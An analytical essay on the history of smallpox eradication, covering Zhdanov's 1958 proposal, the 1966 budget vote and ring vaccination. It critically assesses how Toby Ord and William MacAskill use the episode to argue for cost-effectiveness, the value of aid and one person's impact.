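# Smallpox eradication as a hopeful precedent in the writing of Toby Ord and William MacAskill

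## How smallpox was eradicated, and who Zhdanov was

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, meaning that deliberate effort permanently reduced its cases to zero worldwide. The campaign grew out of a proposal by Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist and deputy minister of health. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it from 1959, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others, have since held it up as an example of what deliberate effort can achieve.

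### The disease and its death toll

The variola virus caused smallpox and spread from person to person, mainly in droplets from coughs and sneezes. A newly infected person usually felt nothing for ten to fourteen days. Two or three days of fever and headache followed, and then a rash of hard bumps that filled with pus, thickest on the face, arms and legs. The American epidemiologist William Foege (2011), in *House on Fire*, recalls that patients smelled like a dead animal, and that the smell could be recognized from a hospital corridor. No treatment existed. Survivors were immune for life, but many had permanent scars and some were blind.

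The death rate depended heavily on the strain. Our World in Data's *Smallpox* puts it at around 30 percent for variola major, the severe type, and below 1 percent for variola minor. Foege gives rates of 30 to 40 percent in Asia and 20 to 30 percent in West and Central Africa, while deaths were rare in South America and parts of East Africa.

Estimates of how many people smallpox killed in the twentieth century run from 300 million to 500 million, partly because writers have mixed up two periods. Donald Henderson, the American physician who directed the eradication programme, gave both numbers. According to Our World in Data, his 300 million covers the twentieth century, while his "at least half a billion" covers the last hundred years of the disease's existence, from the 1870s on. The extra decades can hardly explain the whole gap, because smallpox would have had to kill almost 9 million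 people a year before 1900, compared with an average of about 4 million a year afterwards.

The larger problem is that most of the deaths happened where nobody kept reliable records. Governments reported about 132,000 cases in 1967, when the true number was probably between 10 and 15 million. In 1973 a WHO search team found 10,000 cases in an Indian state that had been reporting about 500 a week. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), thinks 300 million deaths plausible because the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed at least 21 million people in under a year. That comparison supports little more than the order of magnitude. For the twentieth century alone, 300 million is the safer number, though still a rough guess.

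In 1796 the English physician Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protected people against smallpox. By the middle of the twentieth century, vaccination had largely eliminated smallpox from Europe and North America, but the disease remained endemic, meaning constantly present, in South Asia, Indonesia, Brazil and much of Africa.

### Zhdanov's proposal

Zhdanov was born in 1914 and took charge of communicable disease control in the Soviet Union in 1951. The country had already eliminated guinea worm, a parasite, from its Central Asian republics in 1932 and stopped the spread of smallpox in 1936. According to Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues (1988), in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, these successes led Zhdanov to study which other infections might be eliminated. A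 profile in the magazine Works in Progress, *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* (2020), credits him with leading both campaigns, but this cannot be right, since he was about eighteen when the first ended and about twenty-two when the second did. Gordon Irlam's admiring essay, *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* (2012), mentions that he also took part in the Soviet biological warfare programme.

In 1958 Zhdanov came to Minneapolis for the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of member states that governs the WHO. The Soviet Union had stayed away from the organisation for most of the previous decade. Zhdanov opened by complimenting the hosts, quoting President Thomas Jefferson's 1806 prediction to Jenner that future peoples would know smallpox only from history.

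The case that followed was mostly practical. Travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing smallpox back into the Soviet Union, which recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. Every country free of the disease had to keep vaccinating its people for as long as smallpox survived anywhere. A few years of concentrated effort would cost less than vaccinating forever. Zhdanov proposed compulsory vaccination throughout the endemic countries with freeze-dried vaccine, which keeps in hot climates, and the Soviet Union offered 25 million doses. The written report allowed ten years for the job, though the accompanying draft resolution allowed four or five.

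Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first Director-General, had proposed a smallpox eradication programme before Zhdanov, in 1953, but the Assembly turned it down in 1955 as unrealistic. When Zhdanov proposed it again in 1958, nearly every delegate who spoke was in favour, although several thought the timetable too optimistic. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, a study based on the WHO's archives, describe how Ireland and New Zealand then submitted amendments asking for information on costs and practicalities first. The Assembly therefore passed a request for a study that year. The Director-General reported that about 977 million people lived in endemic areas, and the Assembly adopted the eradication programme in 1959.

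Accounts of these votes conflict. Irlam writes that Zhdanov's proposal was so contentious that it passed by only two votes. Henderson, interviewed in Henderson and Klepac (2013), *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, says that the Assembly approved it by acclamation and that the two-vote margin came in 1966. The official history, by Fenner and colleagues, confirms Henderson's account, recording a unanimous vote in 1959 and giving the count for 1966. Henderson co-wrote that history, so it is not independent evidence, but Bhattacharya and Campani, who criticise the history severely, also found that the committee handling the Soviet plan in June 1958 accepted the plan unanimously. Irlam has mistaken the margin of a later budget vote for the margin on Zhdanov's original proposal.

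### The lean years and the vote of 1966

The 1959 agreement was easy to reach partly because it committed nobody to spending much. Manela describes a programme that existed largely on paper for the next several years, with an annual budget of $100,000 to $200,000, one medical officer in Geneva and four staff in the field. The WHO was putting its money and people into a malaria campaign that the United States strongly backed.

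Bhattacharya and Campani dispute the common story that little happened before 1967. India ran pilot projects in every state in 1960 and 1961 and began a national campaign in 1962. Pakistan had started its own in 1961. The official history's figures lend them some support. The number of countries or territories where smallpox was endemic fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 at the start of 1967. National governments achieved much of this decline with little help from the World Health Organization.

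By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing. Mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, and many health officials concluded that eradicating any disease was impossible. Others thought smallpox was a better target, since it had no insect carrier or animal host and a good vaccine already existed. In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson pledged American help to end smallpox by 1975.

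The Director-General, Marcolino Candau, put a ten-year plan to the Assembly in May 1966. It called for $2.4 million from the WHO's budget for the first year, about ten times the previous allocation. Most of the industrialised countries, which paid the bulk of the WHO's costs, disliked the increase. France proposed about $1 million for smallpox, with Soviet support, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. The Assembly rejected both proposals, then passed Candau's budget by 60 votes to 26, with 12 abstentions.

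The famous two-vote margin comes from this ballot. The budget needed a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which that day meant 58 votes, and it got 60. Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, but the budget would have failed if three supporters had voted against it. The vote was on the WHO's whole budget for 1967. Eradication had already been WHO policy for seven years, and the delegates were arguing over how much to spend on it.

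Candau wanted an American to run the intensified programme. According to *A Pox on Smallpox* (2009), Jonathan Tucker's review of Henderson's memoir, Henderson said that Candau expected the programme to fail and wanted the United States to take the blame. But Isao Arita, who later succeeded Henderson, remembered that Candau had defended the programme before the WHO's Executive Board in 1966. The official history supports Henderson's account of Candau's private doubts.

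Henderson was then at the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American public health agency in Atlanta, preparing a smallpox and measles programme for West and Central Africa. In July 1966 senior WHO staff cut the smallpox unit's travel money from $6,400 to $2,400, enough for about three trips, and Henderson offered to withdraw from the new job. The WHO restored the funds, and he took up the post that autumn, when smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year.

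### Surveillance and containment

The 1966 plan had two parts. The first was mass vaccination, which WHO planners thought would end transmission once it reached 80 percent of a population. The second was surveillance and containment, which meant finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. Many writers call this ring vaccination. Zhdanov had recommended a similar method in his 1958 report, the "Leicester system", an English practice of quickly identifying and isolating patients. Most planners expected containment to matter late in a campaign, when mass vaccination had left only a few cases.

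Foege's experience in eastern Nigeria changed that order. In December 1966 he was working there for the CDC's programme when a missionary reported smallpox in a village. The team had little vaccine and, as he recalls in Emory University's *The smallpox chronicles*, had learned that no more was coming. They could not vaccinate the whole region, so they had to decide whose vaccination would do the most to stop the virus.

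They began by looking for every case. Missionaries in the area talked to one another by radio each evening at seven, and Foege asked them for help. They sent runners from village to village with photographs of the rash to ask children whether they had seen anyone who looked like that, according to an account from Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2006). Foege's team then went wherever the runners had found patients and vaccinated the people who lived with them, other villagers and people along the nearby roads. If new cases appeared, the team did the same around each one.

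Several features of smallpox made this work. Almost everyone who caught the virus developed visible symptoms, and only people with symptoms passed it on, so searchers could find the sources of infection by looking for symptoms. Transmission usually took close contact. Each generation of cases appeared ten to fourteen days after the last, and vaccination could prevent or soften the disease even some days after exposure, so a team that arrived after the first patient fell ill could still protect that patient's contacts. Once all of those contacts were immune, the virus could not spread further. Foege had fought forest fires as a student and compared the method to a fire line, a strip of bare ground that stops a fire by separating it from its fuel.

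The first village had 19 cases, and the outbreak was over in four weeks. Two smaller outbreaks nearby ended within three weeks. By the end of June 1967, transmission appeared to have stopped across Nigeria's Eastern Region, although the teams had vaccinated only 750,000 of its 12 million people. This was imperfect evidence for containment, because some of the 750,000 were vaccinated in mass campaigns in two towns, and smallpox had probably never been permanently present in most of the region. But it persuaded Foege's colleagues. In July 1968, nearly all the countries in the West and Central African programme that still had endemic smallpox made finding and containing outbreaks their priority, while continuing mass vaccination. The last known case in West and Central Africa occurred in May 1970.

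Henderson was more reserved about the method and who deserved credit for it. In a 2008 interview with the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, he called Foege one of the first to apply a strategy that the WHO's 1966 plan already described. In the later interview with Klepac, he ranked good vaccine and a better way of giving it above containment. In 1967, perhaps 80 percent or more of the vaccine intended for the programme was seriously substandard; by 1973, all of it met the required standard. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and vaccinators could learn to use it in fifteen minutes. With reliable vaccine, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up containment programmes.

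In India, reports of cases passed slowly through a chain of offices and often arrived too late for anyone to contain the outbreak. So the programme sent about 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, in repeated ten-day sweeps, with vaccination teams following them. India's last case came in May 1975, little more than eighteen months after the first search.

### The last cases

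The last natural infection with variola major occurred in Bangladesh in October 1975. Variola minor lasted two years longer in the Horn of Africa. Search teams in Ethiopia had to follow nomads through a civil war, and officials in Somalia concealed outbreaks. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a cook in the Somali town of Merca, whose case is dated 26 October 1977. In 1978 the virus escaped from a university laboratory in Britain, infecting two people and killing one of them.

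WHO teams spent two years looking for hidden cases and found none. A later chapter of the official history, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, records that on 8 May 1980 delegates of all 155 member states accepted that smallpox was gone.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who made their careers as philosophers at Oxford, co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) introduces that approach to general readers. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Ord, MacAskill and other effective altruists have used the history of smallpox to support three claims: that helping others can be very cost-effective, that one person can make a vast difference, and that rival states can act together against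 a shared threat.

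## The argument that smallpox shows how cheaply lives can be saved

Ord uses smallpox eradication to make two arguments about money. In an essay on global health, he argues that the eradication programme saved lives for less than $4 each. In talks in 2013, he argued that the end of smallpox would justify everything rich countries have ever spent on foreign aid, even if aid had achieved nothing else. The two arguments rest on different figures and have different weaknesses.

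### Less than $4 a life

Ord's essay, *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, is mainly about how much health programmes differ in what they achieve for the same money. Training a guide dog and its owner costs about $40,000 in the United States. In Africa, surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that causes blindness, costs less than $20 per patient cured, so $40,000 could cure more than 2,000 people. To compare programmes that target different illnesses, Ord uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which combines years lost to early death with years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. In a survey of 108 health interventions for poor countries, the median intervention prevented 5 DALYs per $1,000 and the best prevented 300.

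Ord brings in smallpox as a case that beat everything in the survey. He puts the total cost of eradication at about $400 million and the number of lives saved so far at more than 100 million:

$400 million ÷ 100 million lives = $4 per life

Since the number of lives is a minimum, the cost is less than $4 per life saved. Ord adds that smallpox had been costing developing countries about $70 million a year in vaccination and treatment and more than $1 billion a year in lost productivity, so eradication repaid its cost every few months. He calls eradication "an excellent proof of just how cost-effective global health can be".

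The claim about repayment is weaker. According to *Eradicating Smallpox*, a case study in Ruth Levine's collection *Millions Saved* (2007), the productivity figure extrapolates from an estimate for India alone. It also consists largely of the lost earnings of people who died, so adding it to the lives saved counts the same deaths twice. Without it, the yearly savings were about $70 million in developing countries and $350 million in industrialised ones, which would still repay $400 million in about a year. However, Our World in Data knows of no reliable estimate of the savings.

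MacAskill compares smallpox with war to show how many lives eradication saved. In a passage of *Doing Good Better* reproduced in the blog post *Eradicating Smallpox v. World Peace* (2015), he writes that smallpox killed 1.5 to 3 million people a year before its eradication, so eradication saved 60 to 120 million lives over forty years. Wars, genocides and terrorism since 1973 killed about 12 million people. By this count, ending smallpox saved at least five times as many lives as world peace would have saved over the same period.

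Ord makes a similar comparison in his essay, but the gap is much smaller. He uses the average for war and genocide over the whole twentieth century, 2.3 million deaths a year. At that rate, forty years of peace would save 92 million lives, about as many as the end of smallpox. MacAskill's period is the fairer match for the years without smallpox, but it leaves out both world wars. MacAskill also compares actual war deaths with projected smallpox deaths, and does not count the danger of nuclear war that peace would remove. In *Errata for Doing Good Better*, he corrects several details of the book's smallpox story but leaves these numbers unchanged.

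### Why the estimates run from $4 to $25

Other writers put the cost per death averted higher than Ord does. Giving What We Can, the organisation Ord founded for people who pledge a tenth of their income to charity, estimates it at $5 in *The Best Public Health Interventions of the 20th Century* (2015). The development economist Owen Barder estimates it at $25 in the Center for Global Development's *Is Aid a Waste of Money?* (2013).

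| Source | Cost of eradication | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | about $400 million | over 100 million | under $4 |
| Giving What We Can | $300 million | at least 50 million | $5 |
| Barder | about $1.5 billion | at least 60 million | $25 |

All three estimates probably started from the same spending. The case study in *Millions Saved* records $98 million from international donors and $200 million from the countries where smallpox was endemic, for the years 1967 to 1979. Ord and Giving What We Can cite the same part of the WHO's official history for their totals, but Ord's is $100 million higher, and he does not explain the difference. (Giving What We Can's division is also slightly off, since $300 million divided by 50 million lives is $6.) Barder's $1.5 billion is most likely the same $300 million in 2013 prices, since American consumer prices rose roughly fivefold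 in between. Inflation therefore accounts for most of the gap between $4 and $25 per life. If Barder had used Ord's 100 million lives, he would have got $15. Barder's figure is the better guide to what a dollar can do now.

The $300 million figure is rough. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the official history, warns that the accounts look more precise than they are, partly because many donors gave goods such as vaccine instead of cash. The figure also covers only the last stage of eradication. Many countries had paid to eliminate smallpox before 1967, some before anyone kept records of public health spending, so Our World in Data thinks the full cost is very hard to estimate. On the other hand, the endemic countries would have spent some of their $200 million on controlling smallpox anyway, so the extra cost of eradicating it was lower than the total.

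The estimates of lives saved come from multiplying a yearly death toll by the number of years since eradication. Over forty years, 1.5 million deaths a year gives 60 million and 3 million gives 120 million. Henderson's estimate of half a billion deaths in smallpox's last century averages 5 million a year, which would give 200 million, but that average includes decades when the disease was far more widespread. The case study puts deaths in 1966 at 1.5 to 2 million, which over forty years gives 60 to 80 million. Ord's figure of 100 million implies about 2.5 million deaths a year.

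This method assumes that without eradication the same number of people would have died of smallpox every year. The toll might well have fallen, since smallpox was already declining before the intensified programme began, or it might have risen as populations grew. A constant rate becomes less reliable over longer periods, yet the method adds at least 1.5 million lives to the total for each further year and nothing to the cost. So 60 million is a cautious estimate, but the true number could be lower.

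Ord's main claim still holds. Giving What We Can counts 30 to 40 years of life for each death averted. At Barder's $25 a death, and using the lower figure, each year of life cost about 83 cents, while the best intervention in Ord's survey cost $3.33 per DALY. Even if smallpox would have died out anyway ten years later, and the programme prevented only 15 million deaths, the cost would be $100 a death, or $3.33 per year of life, the same as the best intervention in the survey.

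### Charging all foreign aid to smallpox

Ord's second argument is a reply to economists who think foreign aid has largely failed. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Foreign aid skepticism* quotes two of them. Dambisa Moyo wrote that Africa had received more than $1 trillion over sixty years and that it had done little good. William Easterly complained that the West had spent $2.3 trillion over five decades but had still not got four-dollar bed nets to poor families.

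In *Aid works (on average)*, a talk at the Oxford Forum for International Development, Ord (2013) replied that the critics had left out aid's biggest successes. Those successes were in health, which received only a small part of the money, whereas the critics were looking for economic growth. Ord gave a seminar on the same theme in Washington that March. The Center for Global Development's announcement, *Aid Works! (On Average)* (2013), summarises his conclusion that the big wins "more than justify all aid spending to date".

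In December, Barder published the numbers and credited Ord with the idea. Rich countries had given about $2.6 trillion in aid since 1960, or $4.7 trillion in 2013 prices. Barder supposed that all this money had achieved only the eradication of smallpox, and took the low estimate of deaths averted:

$4.7 trillion ÷ 60 million deaths averted = about $78,300 per death averted

Britain's National Health Service follows the advice of an institute, NICE, on which treatments are worth their price. Barder puts NICE's limit at roughly £100,000 ($160,000) per death averted, so aid saved lives for less than half of what Britain accepts paying at home. MacAskill makes the same argument in *Doing Good Better*, and arrives at $40,000 a life there, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Aid effectiveness*. Dividing either Easterly's $2.3 trillion by 60 million or Barder's $4.7 trillion by 120 million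 gives about that figure.

The argument accounts for failed aid, because the $4.7 trillion includes the cost of every failure. But it credits aid with all the deaths averted, although aid paid for only a third of the campaign after 1967 and the affected countries paid for the rest. If aid gets credit for only a third of the deaths averted, or 20 million, the cost rises to $235,000 per death averted, and the argument fails by Barder's own standard.

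Barder acknowledges who paid for the campaign but argues that it succeeded because of foreign aid. He concedes that no one can be certain what would have happened without it. Asking that question is better than dividing the credit by share of the bill. If the campaign would have failed without donors, aid saved all 60 million people, even though the endemic countries' money was just as necessary. If those countries would have eradicated smallpox later by themselves, aid prevented only the deaths in between. To pass the test at $160,000 a death, aid must have prevented about 29 million deaths. With 1.5 to 2 million people dying each year, it must have brought eradication forward by fifteen to twenty years. This is far from certain, given how much national governments had achieved before 1967.

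But Barder's standard is much too strict for a disease that mostly killed children. In *Taking Charity Seriously*, a talk at Google, Ord (2013) explained that the health service will pay £20,000, and sometimes up to £30,000, for one year of healthy life. A limit of £100,000 per death therefore fits a patient who gains only three to five years. Thirty years would be worth £600,000, or about $900,000 at the exchange rate Ord used. Aid easily passes by that measure, because it needs to have prevented only about 5 million deaths. It would have done so if eradication had taken around three years longer without it.

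Assuming that all other aid achieved nothing leaves out the possibility that aid does harm. The philosopher Larry Temkin points out that aid groups can offer better pay and conditions than local employers, and so attract highly qualified people from across a region, who may leave jobs where their neighbours needed them. In *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) replies that Temkin offers no evidence about how large such harms are. He also quotes Easterly and another well-known critic of aid, Angus Deaton, who both count smallpox eradication among aid's successes. If aid deserves the credit for all 60 million lives saved, the rest of aid would have to have caused some 30 million deaths to reverse the result, even by Barder's stricter standard.

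### Averages and the next dollar

Aid can work on average even if most of it fails. International donors spent $98 million on smallpox out of $2.6 trillion in total aid, or less than one dollar in 26,000, and in Barder's calculation that spending produces the whole benefit. This is a good answer to anyone who says that aid as a whole has been a waste, but it gives no reason to think that a typical aid project is worthwhile, or that governments should give more to the projects they already fund.

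A donor deciding what to do now needs to know the marginal value of a donation, meaning the good that one more dollar would do. Ord made this point to his Google audience, explaining that once a bed-net programme has covered 80 percent of a population, reaching the last 20 percent can cost far more per person. He estimated that nets against malaria saved a life for about $3,300, more than a hundred times Barder's figure for smallpox. Donors can no longer save lives by funding smallpox eradication, because it is already complete.

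Even during the campaign, the average cost was a poor guide to how much good another dollar would do. In July 1975 the WHO's smallpox staff expected to fall $2.85 million short over three years, and the following February Henderson warned that there was no money for Ethiopia beyond April or May. That $2.85 million would have decided whether smallpox survived if the campaign had collapsed for lack of it, but would have bought only a temporary fall in cases if the campaign had collapsed for some other reason. Most of the benefit of eradication comes from reaching zero cases, and donors could not know beforehand whether the campaign would get there.

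Hindsight makes the $4 figure look better in another way. Writers cite the smallpox campaign because it succeeded, while the WHO's larger campaign against malaria failed. A 1966 estimate of what an eradication programme would achieve should have allowed for failures like that one. Ord's argument about aid includes the cost of failures, at least those that aid paid for, but his figure of $4 a life leaves it out.

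Ord could fairly answer that his essay is about how cost-effective global health *can* be, and one example is enough to establish that. MacAskill answers that donors don't have to fund the average project, so what matters is the quality of the best programmes they can identify, just as someone testing whether turmeric relieves depression would learn little from the general record of herbal remedies. This is right, but the argument then depends little on smallpox. The case for bed nets rests on randomised trials, including 22 in one review that MacAskill cites, and would be just as strong if smallpox still existed.

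### What the figures mean for existential risk

Researchers can roughly estimate how many people smallpox killed each year before eradication, and they know it has killed nobody since. They have no comparable figures for human extinction, which has never happened. If a programme to prevent extinction succeeds, the world will look the same as it would have if there had been no danger.

In a footnote to his 2019 article, MacAskill supposes that $10 billion of well-chosen spending would lower the risk of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points. A gift of $10,000 would then have a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction, which would save seven people now alive, on average, at about $1,400 each. He adds five million future people, assuming that the population stays constant for the 600 million years that the Earth remains habitable. With lifetimes of about eighty years, the answer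 should be closer to fifty million. This error matters less than the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which MacAskill assumes for illustration. If the true reduction were a hundredth of that, saving each person now alive would cost about $140,000.

Smallpox eradication shows that prevention can be extraordinarily cheap compared with the harm it prevents, which is a reason to look for similar opportunities elsewhere, including in work on existential risk. But it doesn't show how cost-effective that work would be. In written evidence on aid to a British parliamentary committee, Ord gave a sensible account of how to treat spending on programmes whose effects nobody can measure. He wrote that some of these programmes are probably excellent and that a good portfolio may include many of them. But he added that some are probably hundreds of times better than others, and that donors' inability to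 tell which is "a significant downside".

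## The argument that one person can make a vast difference

Estimates of cost per life treat the lives saved as a result of the money spent on smallpox, whereas Gordon Irlam and MacAskill credit one person, Viktor Zhdanov. Both rank him among the people who have done the most good in history, and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* estimates that he prevented 10 to 20 million deaths. That estimate depends mainly on how much longer smallpox would have lasted without him.

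### The case for Zhdanov

Irlam's *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* calls Zhdanov the most important person of the last millennium. Irlam considers the eradication of smallpox the greatest achievement of that period and asks who was responsible. Henderson, who ran the programme and received the awards, usually gets the credit, but Irlam regards him as an agent, someone hired to pursue a goal that others had chosen. If Henderson had refused the job, somebody else would have taken it. Zhdanov was a principal, because he chose the goal and so created the job. Irlam admits that one could look further back, to a subordinate who suggested the plan or a schoolteacher who interested Zhdanov in science, but stops at Zhdanov because he seems to have acted freely.

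MacAskill has acknowledged that he based his account of Zhdanov on Irlam's posts and failed to cite them. He told the story twice in 2015, in *Doing Good Better* and in a Boing Boing article, *The best person who ever lived is an unknown Ukrainian man*. The English edition of *Viktor Zhdanov—my Husband* (1996), a memoir by Zhdanov's widow, Bukrinskaya, reprints the article.

The two versions differ on what would have happened without Zhdanov. According to the article, smallpox "might not have been eradicated even today". According to the book, someone else would probably have started a campaign, because the problem was so serious. The book's view is more plausible. Chisholm had already proposed a smallpox programme in 1953. Irlam thought that smallpox would have survived without Zhdanov, but relied on a two-vote margin that belongs to the 1966 budget vote. MacAskill has corrected the book's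 statement that the WHO had never before agreed to eradicate a disease, since the WHO was already supporting a campaign against malaria. The delegates of 1958 were familiar with the idea of eradication, and Zhdanov had to persuade them to apply it to smallpox.

In 2020 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave its annual award to Zhdanov and Foege. The award is for people who greatly improved the present without much recognition at the time, according to the institute's podcast with Foege and Zhdanov's family, *Future of Life Award 2020* (2020). Earlier winners included Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers who helped prevent accidental nuclear war. Popov, Capasso and Naraeva report in *Viktor Mikhailovich Zhdanov and the eradication of smallpox* (2022) that at the ceremony MacAskill again called Zhdanov the best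 person who ever lived.

Zhdanov seems to have seen his life differently. His stepson, Michael Bukrinsky, told the institute that Zhdanov mentioned smallpox only occasionally and never presented it as his main accomplishment. Zhdanov wrote in the last entry of his diary that he had failed to do what he should and could have done.

Foege, the other winner, does not fit Irlam's principle. He was hired to pursue a goal that others had set, and earned the prize by finding a faster way to reach it.

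### How MacAskill gets to 10 to 20 million

MacAskill starts from the upper estimate of lives saved by the end of smallpox, 120 million, and grants that a later campaign would have saved many of those people anyway. Zhdanov's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him, is therefore limited to the deaths that would have occurred before eradication came by another route. MacAskill supposes that this would have taken ten more years, and concludes that Zhdanov prevented between 10 and 20 million deaths, about as many as three decades of world peace would have prevented.

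MacAskill's range does not match the figures in the rest of the book. The passage in *Eradicating Smallpox v. World Peace* gives 1.5 to 3 million smallpox deaths a year, or 15 to 30 million in ten years. His range implies 1 to 2 million a year, and he does not explain the lower rate. The comparison with peace is also imprecise. The book gives 12 million deaths from war, genocide and terrorism in about forty years. At that rate, thirty years would give 9 million, slightly below the bottom of his range.

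Multiplying the delay by a yearly death toll is a reasonable method, even though deaths fell throughout the campaign. If the campaign had started ten years later and gone the same way, the world would have spent ten more years at the death rate from before the decline, so the right figure is the toll at the start. In 1966 that was 1.5 to 2 million, which gives 15 to 20 million deaths for a ten-year delay. This assumes the toll would have stayed level during the wait. If national vaccination campaigns had kept reducing it, the total would be lower, and MacAskill's 10 million could be about right.

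The weak point is the ten-year figure, which MacAskill introduces with the word "suppose" and doesn't argue for. At 2 million deaths a year, each year added or removed changes the answer by 2 million lives.

### Sharing the credit

Zhdanov was one of many people whose work the campaign needed. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply by a share of the credit:

years gained × deaths per year × share of credit = deaths prevented

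Suppose that Zhdanov, Henderson, Foege and the delegates who passed the 1966 budget each deserve a quarter of the credit, with the delegates counted as one contributor. If their work ended smallpox ten years sooner, and the disease would have killed 2 million people a year, Zhdanov's share is 10 × 2 million × ¼, or 5 million lives saved.

| Years gained | Full credit | A quarter of the credit |
|---|---|---|
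| 1 | 2 million | 500,000 |
| 10 | 20 million | 5 million |
| 20 | 40 million | 10 million |

The two columns measure different things. Someone deciding whether to act should ask what will happen if they don't, and count the full difference even if many other people are also necessary. But if losing any one of the four would have made the campaign fail, each of them made the whole difference, so adding their achievements together counts every life four times.

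The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, across every order in which the contributors could have joined. When all four are necessary, only the last to join adds anything, and each is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets a quarter. Equal shares are right only if all four were equally necessary, and they probably weren't. MacAskill thinks that Henderson in particular was replaceable.

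MacAskill concedes that another director might not have been quite as good as Henderson, but treats the difference as unimportant. If a weaker director had needed two more years, about 4 million more people might have died. Henderson would then have had a larger counterfactual impact than Zhdanov, if Zhdanov brought eradication forward by only one year. Whether someone was a principal or an agent therefore does not determine how much difference they made.

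Calling someone the best person who ever lived also requires judging the rivals by the same standard. Readers who replied to the article on Boing Boing nominated Jenner and the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. One reader argued that the founders of modern science had an even stronger claim, since advancing science by a single year would have benefited everything later, including the smallpox campaign. Popov and colleagues put smallpox deaths in eighteenth-century Europe at over 60 million, or about 600,000 a year. By a rough estimate, if Jenner brought vaccination forward by ten years, he could have saved up to 6 million people in Europe alone, and other vaccines followed from his work. Zhdanov may still rank higher, but only under assumptions about how long progress would have been delayed without each man, which nobody can test.

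### How much sooner did smallpox end because of Zhdanov?

Zhdanov spoke for the Soviet government, which wanted to stop travellers from reintroducing smallpox. A generous offer of vaccine also suited a country returning to the WHO. If Zhdanov had not been deputy minister, someone else in the Soviet delegation might have made the same speech, which by Irlam's test would make Zhdanov partly an agent.

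MacAskill writes that Zhdanov had to overcome resistance inside the Soviet Union before he could make the proposal. If that is right, it is the best reason to think that his personal role mattered. Bukrinskaya's recollection that he spent almost all his time at the ministry fighting party bosses and bureaucrats makes it plausible. But when the Future of Life Institute asked where the idea for a global campaign came from, Zhdanov's stepson could point only to the Soviet Union's own success against smallpox and Zhdanov's general interest in ending infectious diseases.

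The slow start raises a larger doubt about how much difference Zhdanov made. The programme had very little money until 1966, by which time malaria eradication had begun to fail and the United States had promised its help. These changes might have produced a serious smallpox programme at about the same time even if Zhdanov had never spoken. In that case, he brought eradication forward by perhaps a year or two.

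Even in the lean years, nearly half of the endemic countries got rid of smallpox. Popov and colleagues write that the Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine until 1966. The Director-General could also present his plan in 1966 as a way to finish what the WHO had already promised. It seems reasonable to estimate that eradication came one to ten years sooner, which would mean 2 to 20 million deaths prevented before dividing the credit. Even the smallest figure in the table, half a million deaths prevented, is an extraordinary result for one person.

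The gain could also have been much larger than ten years. A writer in the effective altruism movement argued in May 2026 that a delay might have made the campaign overlap with the HIV epidemic. Smallpox vaccine contained a live virus, vaccinia, which can cause a spreading and often fatal infection in people with weakened immune systems. Health authorities advise against giving the traditional vaccine to anyone with HIV. Doctors published the first reports of AIDS in 1981, four years after the last natural case of smallpox. A campaign still running in the mid-1980s would have vaccinated people in Africa who did not know they had HIV.

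This is a serious argument, but it holds only if the delay is fairly long. If the campaign had begun five years later and gone equally well, it would have finished in 1982, when HIV was still rare in most places. The ten-year delay that MacAskill assumes would have moved the last cases to 1987, when the vaccine was becoming dangerous, and the delay might then have grown to twenty years or more.

HIV would not necessarily have stopped the campaign. The vaccine was already risky, and Foege told the Future of Life Institute that it had been killing seven or eight people a year in the United States. Health workers kept using it abroad because smallpox was far worse. Surveillance and containment also needed much less vaccination than mass campaigns did. If every date had slipped by ten years, West and Central Africa would still have been free of smallpox by 1980, and the worst difficulties would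 have come in East Africa and the Horn. But if smallpox had survived in even one region, other countries would have had to keep guarding against it.

If HIV did set a deadline for eradication, everyone who saved the campaign time deserves more credit, including Henderson, Foege and the delegates of 1966. The argument therefore supports a higher estimate of Zhdanov's impact but doesn't show that his impact was more exceptional.

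### Zhdanov and biological weapons

Zhdanov later helped to plan the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. In *Return to Obolensk*, the first chapter of the book *Plague*, the science writer Wendy Orent describes how this connection came to light. In 1999 she noticed that an American publication had named a "Vladimir Zhdanov" as one of the programme's main designers, and wondered whether this was the same man. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who had worked in the programme, confirmed that it was.

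Domaradskij was in a position to know, because he had been second in command of the interagency council on molecular biology and genetics that set the programme's general aims and methods. Zhdanov had chaired it. The Federation of American Scientists dates the council to 1972 and lists the defence and health ministries among its members. Domaradskij insisted that he and Zhdanov thought of their work as creating "strains, not weapons", but that distinction is hard to accept because the military had asked for the strains.

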